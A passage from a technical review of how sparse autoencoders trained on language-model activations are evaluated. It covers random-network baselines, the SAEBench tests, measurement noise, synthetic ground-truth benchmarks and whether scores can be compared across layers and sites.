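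$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained Pythia models, the average entropy of latents rises with depth. Explanation scores fall with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not in Pythia-1B. The fall could mean that deeper latents are less meaningful or that abstract latents are harder to describe in a sentence.

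Scores also rise with model size in this study, but the SAEs grow with the models. Each SAE has 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token, so the average latent fires on 0.1% of tokens in Pythia-70M and 0.012% in Pythia-6.9B. The higher scores may come largely from latents firing less often.

Comparisons between sites are even less certain. In the skip-transcoder experiments, SAEs on MLP outputs had detection scores of 67% to 76%, lower than the 0.82 to 0.87 that Chanin measured for four residual-stream SAEs with SAEBench. Without the same judge and mix of activating and contrasting text, that gap is not evidence about the sites.

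### SAEs on networks that never learned anything

Heap and colleagues asked whether explanation scores can separate a trained network from a random one. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three randomised versions of each model:

- every weight drawn again at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
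- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the model's original weights from before training.

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same representation twice.

The control scored near chance. The randomised networks scored much closer to the trained model, and in Pythia-6.9B the fuzzing results overlap. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that explanation scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. That fits the trend here, where the gap was wider in Pythia-70M than in the larger models.

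The latents in the random networks are real patterns, but simple ones. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent at layer 12 fires on the word "trainers". With random weights and trained embeddings, one at layer 24 fires on "tasks". These are easy to describe and easy to test. A random network can produce them because linear maps preserve sparse structure. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then

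$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The features are the same and just as sparse, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also found that small random MLPs can make dense data look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

Entropy did separate the trained model from the randomised networks. It stayed low at every depth in the randomised networks, while the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to explain. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the standard SAE, but a similar explanation score.

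Karvonen and colleagues ran a partial replication at layer 10 of Pythia-1B, comparing the trained model with its untrained version. SAEs on the trained model did much better on tests with labelled concepts but had only slightly better explanation scores. Karvonen and colleagues used detection instead of fuzzing, which may account for some of the difference from Heap and colleagues' results. The two studies agree that an explanation score alone is weak evidence that an SAE found something the network learned.

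### Random parts inside the SAE

The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which came close to trained ones on loss scores, can also score well on explanations. A BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary training. Under this limit, a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every target is almost perpendicular to a random starting point, so each latent can move a long way towards a learned feature.

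Freezing the decoder completely is a stronger test, and it gives the trained SAEs a clearer lead. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score for editing facts was 0.72 with ordinary training and about 0.56 with a frozen decoder. Across all the comparisons with random variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 for explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, but the random variants score high enough that a trained SAE's raw score means little without them for comparison.

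### What a random baseline at each site would add

A randomised network provides a separate baseline score for each site. Suppose SAEs on the residual stream score 0.85 in the trained model and 0.80 in the randomised one, while SAEs on the attention output score 0.75 and 0.60. The residual stream has the higher raw score, but the attention output's gain over its baseline is three times as large (0.15 compared with 0.05).

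The starting points probably differ between the residual stream and attention outputs. The residual stream carries the current token's embedding through every layer, even in a random network, so single-word latents should be easy to find. An attention output is a weighted average over many tokens, and with random weights it may be an indistinct mix of the preceding text. Heap and colleagues tested only the residual stream, so the size of the difference is not yet known.

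The kind of randomisation also has to be the same across layers, sites and model sizes. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained one did, perhaps because the redrawn weights keep the magnitudes of the trained weights. Subtracting the baseline is only a partial correction, since a gain of 0.05 may be harder to achieve near the top of the scale. It is better to report both the trained model's score and the baseline, along with the entropy of the latents.

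### What SAEBench covers

SAEBench has eight tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How little splicing in the SAE harms the model, compared with zeroing the activation |
| Automated explanation | How well a description predicts where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier detects a concept from the best one, two or five latents |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over |
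| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about, say, a city and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a profession classifier from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

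Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for SAEBench, in seven designs and three widths, and also scored some of the Gemma Scope SAEs. All of these SAEs read the residual stream.

| SAEs | Model | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's own | Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 4K, 16K, 65K |
| SAEBench's own | Pythia-160M | 8 | 4K, 16K, 65K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 5, 12, 19 | 16K to 1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 9, 20, 31 | 16K to 1M |

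The comparison of designs therefore covers one layer in each of two models. The Gemma Scope SAEs cover more layers but share one design, so they can show how scores change with depth but not whether the ranking of designs stays the same across layers.

Several test scores depend on layer depth for reasons that have little to do with the SAE. Unlearning scores are near zero at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model, whatever the SAE's width. An earlier version of the absorption test deleted latents and measured the effect on a spelling task. It failed in late layers because the model had already moved the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues replaced it with a method that works at every layer.

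SCR has the same weakness as loss recovered. It starts from the accuracy $A_{\text{base}}$ of a biased classifier, measures the accuracy $A_{\text{abl}}$ after deleting latents, and compares the gain with that of a classifier $A_{\text{oracle}}$ trained on the right concept:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Suppose the biased classifier is 60% accurate and deleting latents raises its accuracy to 67%. The score is 0.20 if the oracle's accuracy is 95%, but 0.50 if it is 74%. The same improvement can therefore score higher at a layer where the concept is hard to read.

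### Do the rankings hold elsewhere?

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and a typical L0, although they reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as their dictionaries grew, but Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this.

The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M. Trends in reconstruction were much the same in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but patterns in the tests with labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tests also used different relative depths in the two models. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which is about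 two thirds of the way through, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is less than halfway through.

The best settings can also change with depth. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse for sparse probing at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, but results were mixed at layer 19. The best sparsity for probing also differed between layers. Because a width and L0 chosen at one layer could put a design at a disadvantage at another, they advise testing new designs at several layers.

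Rankings can reverse even at a single place. In the first release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The earlier result probably came from a large number of dead latents.

### Why concepts are easier to detect at some layers

As with the Qwen toxicity detector, a probe can find a concept in an SAE's latents only if the model represents that concept at that layer. Conversely, if the concept lies along one prominent direction, even a bad dictionary will probably contain something close to it.

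*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same recipe at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, which makes it a good test of whether scores can be compared across layers. The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Test and SAE | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 |
| Sparse probing, random encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 |
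| RAVEL, fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| RAVEL, random decoder | 0.562 | 0.492 |

Sparse probing scores are higher at layer 19 by 0.085 for the trained SAE and by 0.084 for one with random encoder directions. The random encoder learned no concepts at either layer, so its gain must come mostly from the activations. The gains match less closely for JumpReLU SAEs, at 0.109 for the trained SAE and 0.066 for the random one. Most of the difference between the trained SAEs arises because concepts are easier to read at layer 19. Without the random encoder for comparison, the layer 19 SAE would seem to be better at isolating concepts.

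RAVEL shows the opposite pattern, with scores close to 0.5 at layer 19. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and nearly 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. RAVEL edits the token that names the city. By layer 19, the model may already have copied the city's country to later tokens, so the edit comes too late to have much effect. This would also explain why all the random variants score 0.49 to 0.51 there. The test distinguishes SAEs at layer 12 but hardly at all at layer 19.

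A probe on the full activation shows how much of the concept is readable. Karvonen and colleagues found that such probes were 94% accurate on trained Pythia-1B and 84% accurate on an untrained version. An SAE that scores 80% is therefore 14 points below the full activation in the trained model, but only 4 points below it in the untrained one. Papers that compare probing across layers should report the accuracy of the full activation and of a random SAE at each layer.

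### The May 2026 audit

Chanin's audit covers six of the SAEBench tests: sparse probing, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, TPP, SCR, automated explanation and RAVEL. Its main experiments on a real model all use the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the noise measurement was repeated on other SAEs, namely a narrower one at the same place, one at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and one at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

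The table gives the smallest reliable difference between two single runs for all four SAEs. The first column is mostly from the audit, and the rest come from applying the same rule to the audit's rounded figures.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B, 65K | Gemma 2 2B, 16K | GPT-2 small, 32K | Llama 3.1 8B, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
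| Automated explanation | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.028 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

Probing and explanation scores are much less noisy than SCR on all four SAEs, but the thresholds for a reliable gap don't always carry over from one SAE to another. Chanin writes that the noise varies by up to about a factor of two. That is roughly right for several tests, but for SCR with 500 latents the noise varies by a factor of more than eight. A gap of 0.10 on that test would be reliable on the Llama SAE but uninformative on the GPT-2 SAE. All four SAEs read the residual stream, so the thresholds for attention and MLP outputs are unknown.

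These thresholds also don't account for variation from retraining. In Chanin's experiment with four retrained Matryoshka SAE variants, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in one-latent probing with five datasets, and the choice of variant accounted for 5%. Besides reconstruction, only three scores separated the variants better than chance, and they came from the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL.

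Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them 28 times during training. TPP scores fell for all four SAEs whenever the test deleted 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell for all four when it deleted 500. With SCR's usual setting of ten latents, scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin concludes that a score that gets worse with training reflects something other than quality.

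That conclusion is somewhat premature. Karvonen and colleagues found that feature absorption increases with training, so an SAE can get worse at isolating concepts while it gets better at reconstruction. They also recommend SCR and TPP mainly for small numbers of deleted latents, and consider 500 too many for a person to reasonably inspect. The decline at ten latents is harder to dismiss.

**Agreement between tests.** On those four different SAEs, the average rank correlation between pairs of test scores was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. On the four similar Matryoshka variants, it was 0.08. Probing with one latent and probing with ten gave partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. Each figure comes from ranking only four SAEs, so single correlations mean little, but the difference between the averages is plausible. The tests can agree on large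 differences in quality between SAEs and still give no consistent guidance on a small design change.

### Tests where the right answer is known

The strongest part of the audit uses the synthetic activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for SynthSAEBench. A few of the features in this benchmark are common and most are rare. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, so that a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is. Because every feature is known, one can measure how well a dictionary matches the truth. Each latent direction $w_j$ is paired with a different feature direction $d_i$ so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the $P$ pairs:

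$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven sparsities each, and created synthetic versions of three tests. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the SAEs agrees with their ranking by true match, for features common enough that the SAEs should learn them.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
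|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, though with 16 latents nearly every SAE is over 99% accurate, which leaves little difference to rank them by. With ten latents, SCR scores 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that contains the true features, though it looks acceptable when the perfect SAE is left out. This is much better evidence against SCR than the decline in its scores during training, because the perfect SAE can't actually be worse than the trained ones.

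Chanin then changed the statistics of the synthetic features. With ten latents deleted, SCR's correlation with the true match was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were 1.5 times as common. Each variation has only five trained SAEs and one seed, so the exact values are unreliable. But if a test's validity depends on how often features occur, it may work at layer 12 and not at layer 25, which would be a problem for comparing scores across layers.

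The synthetic method assumes that activations are sums of sparse directions, and it can't check explanation scores or RAVEL, which need real language. Its results can also change with the setup. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a smaller synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them and three other designs recovered almost none. With realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK had no such advantage on real activations.

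Chanin says researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five tests that favoured Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best in the larger synthetic benchmark. The claim that they isolate concepts better has decent support from two kinds of evidence, though one comes mostly from a single layer of a single model.

### One reference layer or several

Researchers have good reason to test every design at one agreed place. The model, the difficulty of the activations and the readability of the concepts are then the same for each design, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the design. Researchers can also check each other's work. On one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's average scores were within 0.012 of the published SAEBench results on every test except SCR with 500 latents.

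Comparing scores across layers and sites also takes a lot of compute. Running all of SAEBench takes about 110 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, or about 370 hours for 200 SAEs. Evaluating 200 SAEs at each of three sites in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take almost 29,000 hours, not including training.

A reference layer is therefore a sensible place to develop a design. But results there can't establish that the winner would also win at an attention output or near the end of the network, and years of tuning on layer 12 may produce designs that work best at that layer. Retraining only the best design and its closest rival at a few other places, with several seeds, would test whether their order holds and take less compute than repeating the full comparison. The JumpReLU comparison at nine places in Gemma 2 9B came close to this, though it relied mainly on reconstruction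 and loss.

Averaging scores across layers can hide differences between them. Karvonen and colleagues do not merge their eight tests into one number because the weights would be arbitrary, and the same objection applies to layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives separate tables for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. On RAVEL, the trained SAE beats the one with a random decoder by 0.158 at Gemma's layer 12 and by 0.020 at layer 19. The average, 0.089, would make the trained SAE's advantage look moderate, even though layer 19 could barely have revealed an advantage at all.

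If a single summary is needed, it should average the differences between two designs tested at the same place, never the raw scores of designs tested at different places. It should leave out places where a random SAE does as well as a trained one, and include the number of places where each design did better by more than the noise measured there.
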